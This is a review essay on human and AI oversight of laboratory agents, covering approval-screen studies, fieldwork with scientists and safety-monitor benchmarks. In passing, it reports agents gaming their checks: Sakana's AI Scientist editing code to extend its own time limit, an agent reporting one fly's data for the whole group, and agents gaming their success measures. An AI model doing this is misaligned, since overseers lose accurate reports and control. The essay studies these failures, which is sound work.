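Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the fourth screen, which had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and briefly summarized their combined effect.

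Greater suspicion doesn't account for the whole improvement. Between the first screen and the last, approval of legitimate requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%, while d′ from the pooled decisions rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. Most of the gain came from showing people more facts. The further gain from the summary is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The median decision also took longer on the better screens, at 33 seconds with the summary and 39 with the log, compared with 16 for the plain prompt. The extra time would matter to a reviewer who already has a queue.

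The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the summary or the log. Laboratory samples often have this kind of history, since a well may contain material that has passed through several tubes and two machines.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules beforehand. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a language model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants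 made the final decision and approved 46.1% of them, so only about half of the overreach was stopped.

The remaining group wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for the people who reviewed every action. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random and the comparison is imperfect.

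Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but might well be something a traveller would want. Excluding that action, the group that reviewed every action still accepted 32% of the overreach, and the rules group accepted 61%. A delegation limit that mostly requires the agent to ask will settle very little in advance. Limits such as "one more plate" or "no less than 50 micrograms per millilitre" should work better than Yan's broad categories, because a program can enforce them without asking the person again.

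### Approving the plan

People can also review a plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some could edit the plan, some could supervise the individual steps, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one.

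Editing often made good plans worse. The three plans that started with a perfect score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Editing did help with a plan that combined two transactions in one step, which led the agent to carry out only one of them. The agent never completed this task correctly with the original plan, but succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit it. In another task, the plan was sound but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary, and supervising the steps raised the success rate from 6% or less to more than 20%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so current agents may make subtler mistakes.

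An agent's actions need checking even after a person has approved its plan, because a sound plan can still lead to a wrong action. People are also more useful when they know something the agent doesn't. A scientist who knows that a reagent has been left open since Friday can improve a plan, but a non-specialist may make a correct plan worse by editing it.

### Explanations, pauses and confidence

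*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of ways to make agents' work easier to check. The agent browsed the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the second study, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays.

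For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. People who found an error found it faster with the new display, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were much more confident in it if they had used that display (effect size 0.85, large by convention).

The display's design may partly explain this. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted based on the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. A confidence score from the agent could mislead people in the same way, because the score can be high when the agent is wrong. For a laboratory agent, a tick beside "reagent added" should come from a sensor.

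People also accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable. An explanation can make this worse if it describes a sensible method but gives little detail on how each step went. For example, an agent may describe the method of a protein assay correctly even though one pipette tip drew up no liquid.

Questions that make people think seem more promising than better descriptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. Before their final judgement, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some did both, and others just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. In the Bradford assay run by Choi and colleagues, asking what the plan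 assumed about the serum's concentration might have led someone to check whether the samples fell within the calibrated range.

A pause without a question probably helps less than a pause with one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, and that one of them, forcing people to respond more slowly, did not raise detection.

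Checking partway through a task can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end with checks at intervals chosen by a model, which balances the time a check takes against the time needed to find and redo bad steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error, and an early error can spoil all the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, the intermediate checks cut the time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes that people always recognise a bad state when they see one, and that the agent can redo the work. Because a used-up sample may not be replaceable, a laboratory has to put a check before any step that uses one up, even if the model would schedule the check later.

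### Experts with something at stake

A scientist might fairly object that strangers reviewing a fictional errand have little reason to care. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far results from dull vigilance tests apply to ordinary offices. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said he or she would have checked more if the task had been serious.

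Knowing the subject clearly helps a monitor. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a laboratory should probably choose a supervisor who knows the assay over one who knows AI agents. Even the advanced programmers failed to fix more than two fifths of the defects, and there were only seven of them.

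*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners, like other people, missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they search for a living and know that a miss could kill someone. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

Motivation seems to help somewhat. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from people's own interest in the task. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others improved detection of rare ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A scientist watching her own experiment may therefore do better than a volunteer, but someone supervising a stranger's order in a cloud laboratory has less reason to.

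The experiments with agents are also artificial in a way that probably makes reviewers look better than they would be in practice, because bad cases were so common:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases that reviewers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 50% | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary | 20 | 50% | 24% |
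| Yan, person approves every action | 34 | 39% | 40% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 | 33%, plus 33% that failed visibly | 61% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers against each other. But reviewers missed this many problems when at least a third of the cases were bad, so a laboratory would need strong evidence to assume that its staff will do better when only one case in a thousand is bad.

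### Remedies

Supervisors' attention fades during a shift, and half of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes, so changing supervisors every hour would leave most of it in place. Very short shifts would reduce it further, but each new supervisor has to learn what the agents are doing. For most experiments, it makes more sense to bring a person in for particular decisions than to have someone watch continuously.

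The evidence on planting faults is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. False alarms rose too, as we would expect if people had become more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one. The bursts could still be worthwhile in a laboratory where checking a false alarm takes two minutes. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Laboratories can still use planted faults to measure how many problems a reviewer misses, even if the faults don't improve her detection.

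Wolfe's group also had two people search together, but this did not raise detection. A laboratory that uses two reviewers should probably have each decide before seeing the other's answer, so that neither copies the other's mistake.

Adaptive handover occasionally returns some automated work to a person, especially when their attention seems to be slipping. This fits the finding that people catch more failures when they do a job by hand. But choosing the moment is difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, heart activity and breathing, and none of these reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect. A fixed schedule, such as running every twentieth plate by hand, would avoid the need to detect inattention.

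The experiments with agents most directly support improving the alarms. Participants who missed most silent defects had little trouble when a failed check came with a comment that identified the problem. Yan's participants, who saw a neutral description of each action, often approved it. An alarm should therefore show the evidence of a problem as well as request a decision. For example, it could include the message "All five serum samples are below the lowest calibrant," which gives a scientist more reason to stop the run than "Review results before continuing?" does.

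## Fieldwork and interviews with scientists

Unlike the researchers who ran the experiments on human monitors, scientists in a working laboratory don't know where the mistakes are, so they have to decide for themselves what to check and when to stop. A few studies have looked at how they do this, mostly among people whose agents analyse data.

The most detailed study, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose team tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. The team writes a task, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and examines the outputs and logs. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build and use agents. Their main text doesn't give the number of participants, so the cases show what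 can go wrong but not how often. Because the team's job is to find agents' errors, it probably finds more of them than a busy laboratory that only wants results would.

### From goal to plan to execution

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. It may misunderstand the goal and carry out the wrong plan perfectly, or make a sound plan and abandon it when a tool fails. Their example is the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research projects. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

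Passi and Singh say that a person supervising an agent needs to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. They found that the builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. But the ability to intervene doesn't help someone who can't tell when to use it. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this: volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed them more of the facts.

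### The fly that stood in for the group

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to analyse an experiment on fruit flies. A small LED had turned on and off while the flies walked, and tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame. The agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's standard method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

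Ryo, the lead researcher, called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed the run, it found that the agent had used a single fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. This fly happened to walk at close to the group's average speed.

The team caught this by auditing the agent's steps, but they might have caught it with less work by using a better test. If the flies in the test data had walked at very different speeds, the shortcut would probably have given a wrong answer. Asking for the variation between flies would also have helped, because copies of one fly don't vary. A laboratory could also check for variation when an agent measures samples, in case it reads one well and reports that value for all the replicates.

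Auditing every step takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which the five agents of a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent for a summary is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their own work are often incomplete or wrong.

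The audit came in time because the agent was only analysing data, so the team could rerun the analysis on the same video of the flies walking. If an agent used the wrong solvent in a real reaction and caused a fire, an equally good audit might explain what went wrong, but it would come too late to prevent the fire.

### Labels one frame out of place

Another task required the agent to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). Ryo showed Passi and Singh how he checks such an analysis. He first plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong. He then looks at the leg's speed, smoothed to remove noise, with a visible cutoff between stance and swing. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so he also compares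 them with a separate record of when it walked.

An indexing error can still go unnoticed. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so if an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code runs normally and the plots look plausible.

If each step lasts 20 frames, a one-frame shift mislabels one frame at the start of the swing and one at its end, or 10% of the data. The share of time the leg spends in the air hardly changes, so a summary of it would look fine, but any analysis that depends on exact timing would be less accurate. A laboratory could catch the shift by running the analysis on a short artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame. The same counting mistake in a liquid-handling program could put a reagent in the neighbouring well, and the team might not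 be able to start again.

Passi and Singh use this case to illustrate real-time monitoring, but it is weak evidence on that subject because the team doesn't observe its agents continuously and Ryo was demonstrating a check without time pressure. It does support their advice to show supervisors a few signals that matter to the method instead of a full scrolling log. For a protein assay, the equivalent might be the calibration line with the unknown samples marked on it.

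### How much to tell the agent

The remaining practice Passi and Singh examine is steering, which means setting an agent's limits and guiding it before it starts. The team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to include in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that the agent only had to assemble the pieces.

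In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt than with the maximal one, but it cost more with the maximal prompt because it produced more text. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to cost more because the agent would explore more. The extra guidance seems to have helped slightly, though a small experiment with one team's prompts may not generalise.

Giving away the solution is a problem mainly in testing. A scientist who wants a correct result should tell the agent to average each fly separately if she thinks of it. But she has to foresee the agent's mistakes, and writing them all down could take longer than doing the analysis herself. The team also distinguishes success across different wordings of a task from repeated success with the same wording. A laboratory that always uses one fixed prompt mostly needs the second, but a cloud laboratory whose customers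 write their own requests needs both.

### What scientists want to check

Ai2, a non-profit institute that develops AI models and research tools, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. It recruited them from a network it had built through earlier surveys. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

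Several of the scientists check AI-generated answers against the original publications because they worry about subtle errors stated confidently. They also worry that a tool will retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the requested method, and which files it opened. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission. It proposes tests for some of these problems, such as checking whether a coding agent opens files it isn't authorised to open, but hasn't yet shown that the tests work.

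These checks mostly suit work with texts, code and data. Ai2 does offer its own example of physical work, in which a researcher automates part of a protocol and needs confidence that the system respects temperature limits and the toxicity of materials. A scientist can compare a summary with the original paper at any time before she relies on it, but she has to check a temperature before the heating starts.

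The interviews are more useful for finding concerns than for counting them. Even if Ai2 had chosen its 17 scientists at random, there would be about a 17% chance that none of them held a concern shared by one scientist in ten. And people can report only the mistakes they discovered. Some researchers who manage just a handful of agents on AI safety projects admit they missed cases in which an agent gamed its measure of success, and others may have missed such cases without ever finding out.

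Scientists' trust in an agent also depends on how it presents its work. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) studied an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data. Participants accepted the agent's help if it named its sources, described its steps and let them step in. The citations let them check whether a source supported the agent's recommendation. But scientists' trust in an agent isn't evidence that it is right. An agent could cite the correct method for labelling leg movements and still shift every label by one frame.

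*Atlas* (2026) describes a tool for scientists reviewing a long run that they didn't watch. The tool draws the agent's work as a tree, including options the agent considered but didn't pursue, and links its decisions to the research goal and the outputs. This could expose an agent that tried several analyses and reported only the most impressive one. The 14 people who tested the tool rated the agent's decisions as more transparent and their own workload as lower than with a standard display. These self-reports are encouraging, but a laboratory should also want to know whether people catch more errors with the tree, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display made people more confident in wrong answers.

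Some of the scientists in Ai2's interviews were also protecting their own expertise. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students, and another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher learned nothing. Bainbridge predicted this loss of expertise for industrial operators, and at least some scientists are trying to avoid it. That may get harder once their competitors stop doing the work by hand.

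### People who work with their hands

Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion, biochemistry and primate behaviour. They met participants at their workplaces when possible, so that people could point to their equipment as they talked. Most participants understood "AI" to mean chatbots such as ChatGPT, so their answers are better evidence of why they wouldn't hand over physical work than of what happens when someone supervises an agent doing it.

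Their main reasons were that mistakes would do too much harm, their workplaces make AI tools hard to use, and AI lacks the practical knowledge people gain from experience. The fusion researchers, for example, make delicate fuel capsules in a clean room while wearing full-body suits. A moment's inattention can ruin months of work and endanger other people. The researchers can tell partly by feel whether a capsule is right, and Hou and colleagues point out that neither text nor video records this.

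Someone supervising an agent in such a place through cameras would lose the information that comes from handling the capsules. A suited person in the clean room who handled them herself would have that information, but might not be able to stop and read an approval request on a screen. The laboratory could let her answer by voice or give the decision to a colleague outside, who would know less.

When Hou and colleagues asked for sketches of an ideal assistant, participants preferred systems that stay in the background, for example by monitoring the status of a task or organising the laboratory's knowledge. Having the AI system watch while a person acts is attractive for hazardous work, because if the system misses a problem, the person is no worse off than without it. That advantage will shrink if the person comes to rely on the system and stops checking for problems.

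Interview samples this small provide almost no information about rare accidents. Suppose one scientist in a hundred had seen an AI system cause a dangerous accident. If the 29 people interviewed by Ai2 and by Hou and colleagues were a random sample, there would be about a 75% chance that none of them had seen one.

### Alerts at night and reviews in the morning

When A-Lab's robots stop at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix them from home. No alert goes out if the robots keep running but do the wrong work. These two problems may need people with different skills, and a single student on call would need both. Scientific American describes an automated project at the Innovative Genomics Institute that studies the gut microbes of cattle and is staffed by one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The engineer would be the natural person to call about a jammed machine,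 and the microbiologist about a culture that looks wrong.

Remote repair also works only for some faults. A student at home can't wipe up a spill or smell a leak. A spill of stable, harmless powder may be fine to leave until morning. If a flammable solvent spills, stopping the robots doesn't remove the danger, and someone has to be close enough to respond. Scientific American doesn't quote any of the students or report how often the alerts come, how many faults the students fix from home, or how often a fix makes things worse. A laboratory would need those numbers to copy the arrangement for hazardous materials.

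Many scientists may end up relying on a review the next morning to check their agents' results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* quotes the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva, who expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses that their agents ran overnight, although she says agents aren't fully reliable yet. According to Scientific American, A-Lab iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At that rate, eight hours of automated work would correspond to about 20 working weeks for one person, so a review completed in one morning would have to be very selective.

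Passi and Singh argue that an organisation should decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result, and should give those people time to do it. Otherwise a supervisor can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A graduate student who answers an alert at three in the morning could easily become one, especially if a senior colleague is waiting for the data. The laboratory could reduce the risk by telling students in writing that they may leave the machines stopped until morning if they aren't sure what happened.

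## Tests of AI as a laboratory safety monitor

A second AI system could watch for mistakes by a laboratory's robots overnight, when the student on call may be asleep. To be useful, it would have to know what is dangerous in a laboratory, recognise the danger in camera images and logs, and judge what to do about it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, with exam questions, photographs and recordings. No one seems to have published a test in which one AI model watched another run real experiments while people counted the monitor's misses and false alarms.

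### The case for an AI monitor

A person watching a quiet display usually gets worse at it within half an hour. Software doesn't get bored, and it can read every log, even from a run like AutoDNA's, which had too many steps for a person to review. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that laboratories can't monitor safety continuously by hand because inspections depend on when people are available.

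AI monitors can also react quickly. A system in Liverpool that watches for fires and accidents passes on a temperature reading in about 0.3 seconds, and its image checks take between 2 and 18 seconds. The scientist in the example of the overheating flask, who was awake and nearby, needed 75 seconds to notice the alarm and work out what was wrong.

A laboratory can test an AI monitor far more thoroughly than a person. Measuring how often a scientist misses planted faults can take months, but the monitor can go through a hundred recorded faults in an afternoon, and the laboratory can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

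These advantages are worth little if the monitor doesn't recognise the problem in front of it.

### Knowledge on paper

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested what 19 language models knew about laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. The best scores were 86.55% on the multiple-choice questions and 67.85% when models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves.

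In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas, with the sash of the fume hood open 18 inches and cardboard boxes stacked nearby. The model listed a chemical spill and a blocked escape route as hazards. It was right about the boxes but left out the toxic gas. The answer reads well, and someone who didn't already know the main danger might accept it.

Models did badly on some of the benchmark's open questions, but not all. When they had to predict the consequences of a hazard in their own words, the best score was 85.85%, almost as high as for multiple choice. The models apparently know what happens when something goes wrong, but are worse at noticing, without a hint, that it might. A monitor mainly needs to notice hazards without a hint, because nobody will be there to tell it which part of the experiment to worry about.

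These models are old, and no results for models released in 2026 seem to exist. A new model would probably score higher, but the questions have been public since 2024, so some of the improvement could come from training on them.

### From descriptions to images

A monitor needs both safety knowledge and the ability to see hazards, such as an open bottle of solvent near a hotplate. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this ability in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Because staging real hazards would be unsafe, they used AI models to turn scenarios from LabSafety Bench into structured descriptions and then into realistic pictures. Each description lists the objects, their condition and how they relate to each other, such as a flask near a flame. The final set has 1,207 images from 362 scenarios.

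Chakraborty and colleagues gave seven models each scene's description, its image or both. The models did well with the description and much worse with the image alone. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of hazardous scenes that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. A small model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, scored 0.72 from the description and 0 from the image, so it never correctly flagged a hazardous picture. It scored only 0.11 when given both, so the image seems to have interfered with its use of the text. Another model reached 0.68 from images alone, so the weakness varies a lot between models.

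Some of the success with text came from hints in the descriptions, which labelled objects with properties such as "flammable". Removing these labels lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score from 0.72 to 0.54. A camera image would show such labels only if they were printed on the bottle.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, to describe the scene before judging it and to attend to the relevant part of the image. This nearly doubled F1 on the artificial images and roughly tripled it on a small set of real ones. Training therefore seems able to improve perception, although the score on real images started low and may still be low after tripling.

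The artificial images may make the task too easy. The researchers kept an image only if a vision-language model confirmed that the intended hazards were visible, which removes images where such models can't detect the hazard. A real camera also records scenes where a robot arm hides the hazard.

### A fall of 32 points

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models with questions about 164 laboratory tasks for a robot. The tasks take place at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and range from harmless ones to ones the robot should refuse. The test used photographs of real laboratory scenes, taken by cameras on the robot's head, torso and both wrists. The paper reports that safety performance was on average 32% lower than multiple-choice accuracy.

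The figure is the difference, in percentage points, between scores on two separate tests. One consists of 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the other, the model has to name the unsafe factors and types of hazard, analyse the risk, rate its severity and write a plan. The safety score for these answers is the average of ten measures, six of which compare the model's lists of dangers with the experts' lists. A model that describes a danger correctly but puts it in a neighbouring category can lose points on several measures at once. In the multiple-choice test, a model can gain points by eliminating implausible options. The 32-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much less safe models are in a laboratory.

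The human results suggest that the difference in scoring doesn't fully explain the models' lower safety scores. People fell less than five points, from 92.0% on the multiple-choice questions to 87.3% on the safety score. GPT-5.2, the model with the best safety score, fell from 76.4% to 53.7%. But the people had been trained as annotators and presumably knew how the experts used the categories, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models.

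The separate measures are more useful to someone choosing a monitor. On average, GPT-5.2 named 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the experts' list, but only 41.8% of the factors it named were on that list. As a monitor, it would miss about three in ten unsafe factors and raise many false alarms.

Models also underestimated serious risks. In tasks that called for an alarm or a refusal, GPT-5.2 rated the danger too low 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people. The smaller GPT-5 mini had a slightly lower overall safety score but underestimated the danger only 14.3% of the time. A laboratory choosing between the two by overall score would therefore have picked GPT-5.2, despite its higher rate of underestimating danger. Some of these errors would do no harm, because a model that calls for a stop when it should refuse outright still prevents the action.

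Sun and colleagues found that models pay too little attention to transparent objects, which is a problem in laboratories because they contain a lot of glassware. Higher-resolution images helped models recognise small warning symbols and glassware, and wrist cameras showed details that distant views missed. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed explicit safety rules from the instructions. A laboratory can act on these findings fairly cheaply by placing cameras close to the glassware and writing its safety rules into the monitor's instructions.

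### Current models against chemists

The most recent test of judgement is much harder for both models and people. For *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 22 people with laboratory experience write 756 questions from real records in organic chemistry and materials science. Each question gives the context and some evidence, such as a photograph of a flask or an instrument's output. The model might have to explain what has happened or decide what to do next. Each question has a three-point marking scheme that requires the answer to fit the specific experiment, so sensible general advice earns few marks.

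Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of eight models, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.9%. People also scored low on a subset of 100 chemistry questions, where five participants with PhDs averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% on the same questions. With so few people, the difference between the model and the PhD group could easily be due to chance.

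This is good evidence for using AI monitors where the realistic alternative is an inexperienced person or nobody. It doesn't show that either the model or the chemist is reliable. Both earned fewer than half of the available points, and an average score doesn't measure how often an answer would have caused an accident.

To test whether the models used the pictures, Li and colleagues replaced them with images from other questions, and the average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The drop shows that the models were using the pictures, but it doesn't measure how much a correct picture helps, because a wrong one can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. Experts found two main kinds of error in the three best models' answers. Some answers misread the evidence, which better cameras would help with. Others drew a conclusion or proposed an action that conflicted with the evidence,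 and better cameras wouldn't help with those.

Models did relatively well on questions about following a reaction as it runs, averaging 50.8%, but there were only 30 of these. They did worst on the 425 questions about what to do with the product afterwards, averaging 34.9%. Li and colleagues think this is because the answer often depends on earlier operations and the current state of the sample. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had the same difficulty at approval gates. An AI monitor can at least read the whole history every time, but it still has to work out which parts matter.

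GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers, including their own. Two human experts re-marked about a fifth of Opus 4.7's answers, and their averages for each category were within 1.4 percentage points of the models' averages. This supports the marks given to Opus 4.7, but it doesn't show whether the two marking models scored their own answers too highly.

### Watching a laboratory in Liverpool

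Among these systems, *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working AI safety monitor. The researchers built it for a laboratory at the University of Liverpool where three mobile robots move among the instruments. Colour cameras watch the people, and infrared cameras watch places that might overheat, such as a hotplate. A vision-language model checks whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone may have collapsed. If the system finds a problem, it can play a spoken warning, message the staff, stop the robots or send them somewhere safer.

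The reported scores are 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions, both from simulations that used recordings from the laboratory. The tests involved no fires, and for safety reasons nobody acted out a medical emergency near a moving robot. This was responsible, but it means the scores measure recognition of staged poses.

In the first tests, on 400 images, the better of two small models (LLaVA-Phi3) reached 97.5% accuracy for lab coats and 97% for posture. These results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Across six wordings, LLaVA-Phi3's accuracy on the same posture images ranged from 50% to 97%. The researchers chose the best wording using the same images on which they reported its accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. An earlier preprint, *Chemist Eye* (2025), reported an overall figure of 97% for spotting hazards.

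The published version adds 900 harder images showing up to three people, sometimes partly hidden. LLaVA-Phi3's accuracy on lab coats fell to 83%. The best results on these images were 90% for posture and 86% for lab coats, an average of 88%. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated its headline figure, but averaging these two results is probably close. A laboratory relying on the preprint would have expected about one error in 33 images, but the harder test suggests one in eight.

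The two kinds of error matter differently, and the overall accuracy hides them:

| Check on the harder images | Model | Problems missed | Normal images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person may have collapsed | LLaVA-7B | 2% | 25% |
| Person may have collapsed | LLaVA-Phi3 | 3% | 17% |
| Person may have collapsed | YOLOv8-pose | 37% | 2% |
| Lab coat missing | LLaVA-7B | 14% | 9% |
| Lab coat missing | LLaVA-Phi3 | 23% | 11% |

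YOLOv8-pose, a conventional vision program that locates parts of the body, runs in about nine milliseconds, but it lost track of people who were partly hidden. The language-based models rarely missed someone who might have collapsed, but they raised many false alarms. LLaVA-Phi3 took about 12 seconds per image. Running continuously on one camera, it would check 300 images an hour and, if everyone was fine, wrongly flag about 51 as possible accidents. Many of these false alarms would come in clusters because consecutive images look alike. Waiting for several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would remove some of them, but perhaps not those caused by a technician who kneels for two minutes to fix a pump.

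False alarms about lab coats also cause problems, because the system freezes the robots when it classifies a coat as missing. A robot that stops with a sample in its gripper may spoil a timed experiment. If false alarms stop the robots several times a day, someone will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

The 95% for decisions calls for even more caution, because the researchers had narrowed the model's options. After an accident or a fire, the model was given a map and had to choose positions for the three robots. With only the map, it usually failed, and some of its choices put robots close to the fire. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues then drew safety perimeters around the people and the danger and gave the model only the positions outside them. With this help, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 19 of 20 simulated accidents, but LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only 8 of 20. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model,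 succeeded in 38 of 40 trials across accidents and fires.

Most of the safety came from the filter, which ran before the model chose. LLaVA-7B's remaining errors included robots that blocked each other, positions that didn't exist, and one robot too close to a fire despite the filtered list. A short conventional program could avoid at least the first two. The researchers conclude that these models aren't yet trustworthy for autonomous safety decisions but show promise for alerting people. They suggest fixed safe areas for the robots as a simpler option.

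The paper also acknowledges that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, before the robots could move away. In that case, the useful part of the system is the infrared camera, which has a 0.3-second delay and needs no language model. Smoke detectors, fume hood fire suppression and emergency shutoffs remain the main protection.

Chemist Eye looks for missing lab coats, collapsed people and heat, but it doesn't check whether the robots are doing the right experiment. A camera system like this could score 100% on its tests and still fail to detect Genentech's agent filling a well with bubbles.

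### Checking a protocol before it runs

An AI system can also check for mistakes before an experiment starts. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a typed request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. It discusses the request with the user, divides up the work, calculates the amounts with software tools and reviews its own protocol against a checklist. The review article *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports that the developers of AutoLabs compared 20 configurations on five benchmark experiments.

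The results of that review step cover only the protocol, a file ready for the robot, so even if AutoLabs scored well, sensors would still be needed to detect physical faults.

In an unguided self-check, the model looks for any mistakes, while in a guided one it confirms particular things, such as whether every well stays below its maximum volume. The other tests give some reason to prefer guidance. Chemist Eye's models chose much better positions from a filtered list, and the models in LABSHIELD did worse without explicit safety rules. But a checklist covers only the mistakes its writer thought of, so a laboratory might reasonably run both kinds of check.

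An ordinary program can check many items on a good checklist more reliably than a language model can, including whether ingredients are missing, as they were from GPT-5's plate of sugar water. A language model is more useful for checks that are hard to write exact rules for, such as whether the protocol still answers the scientist's question.

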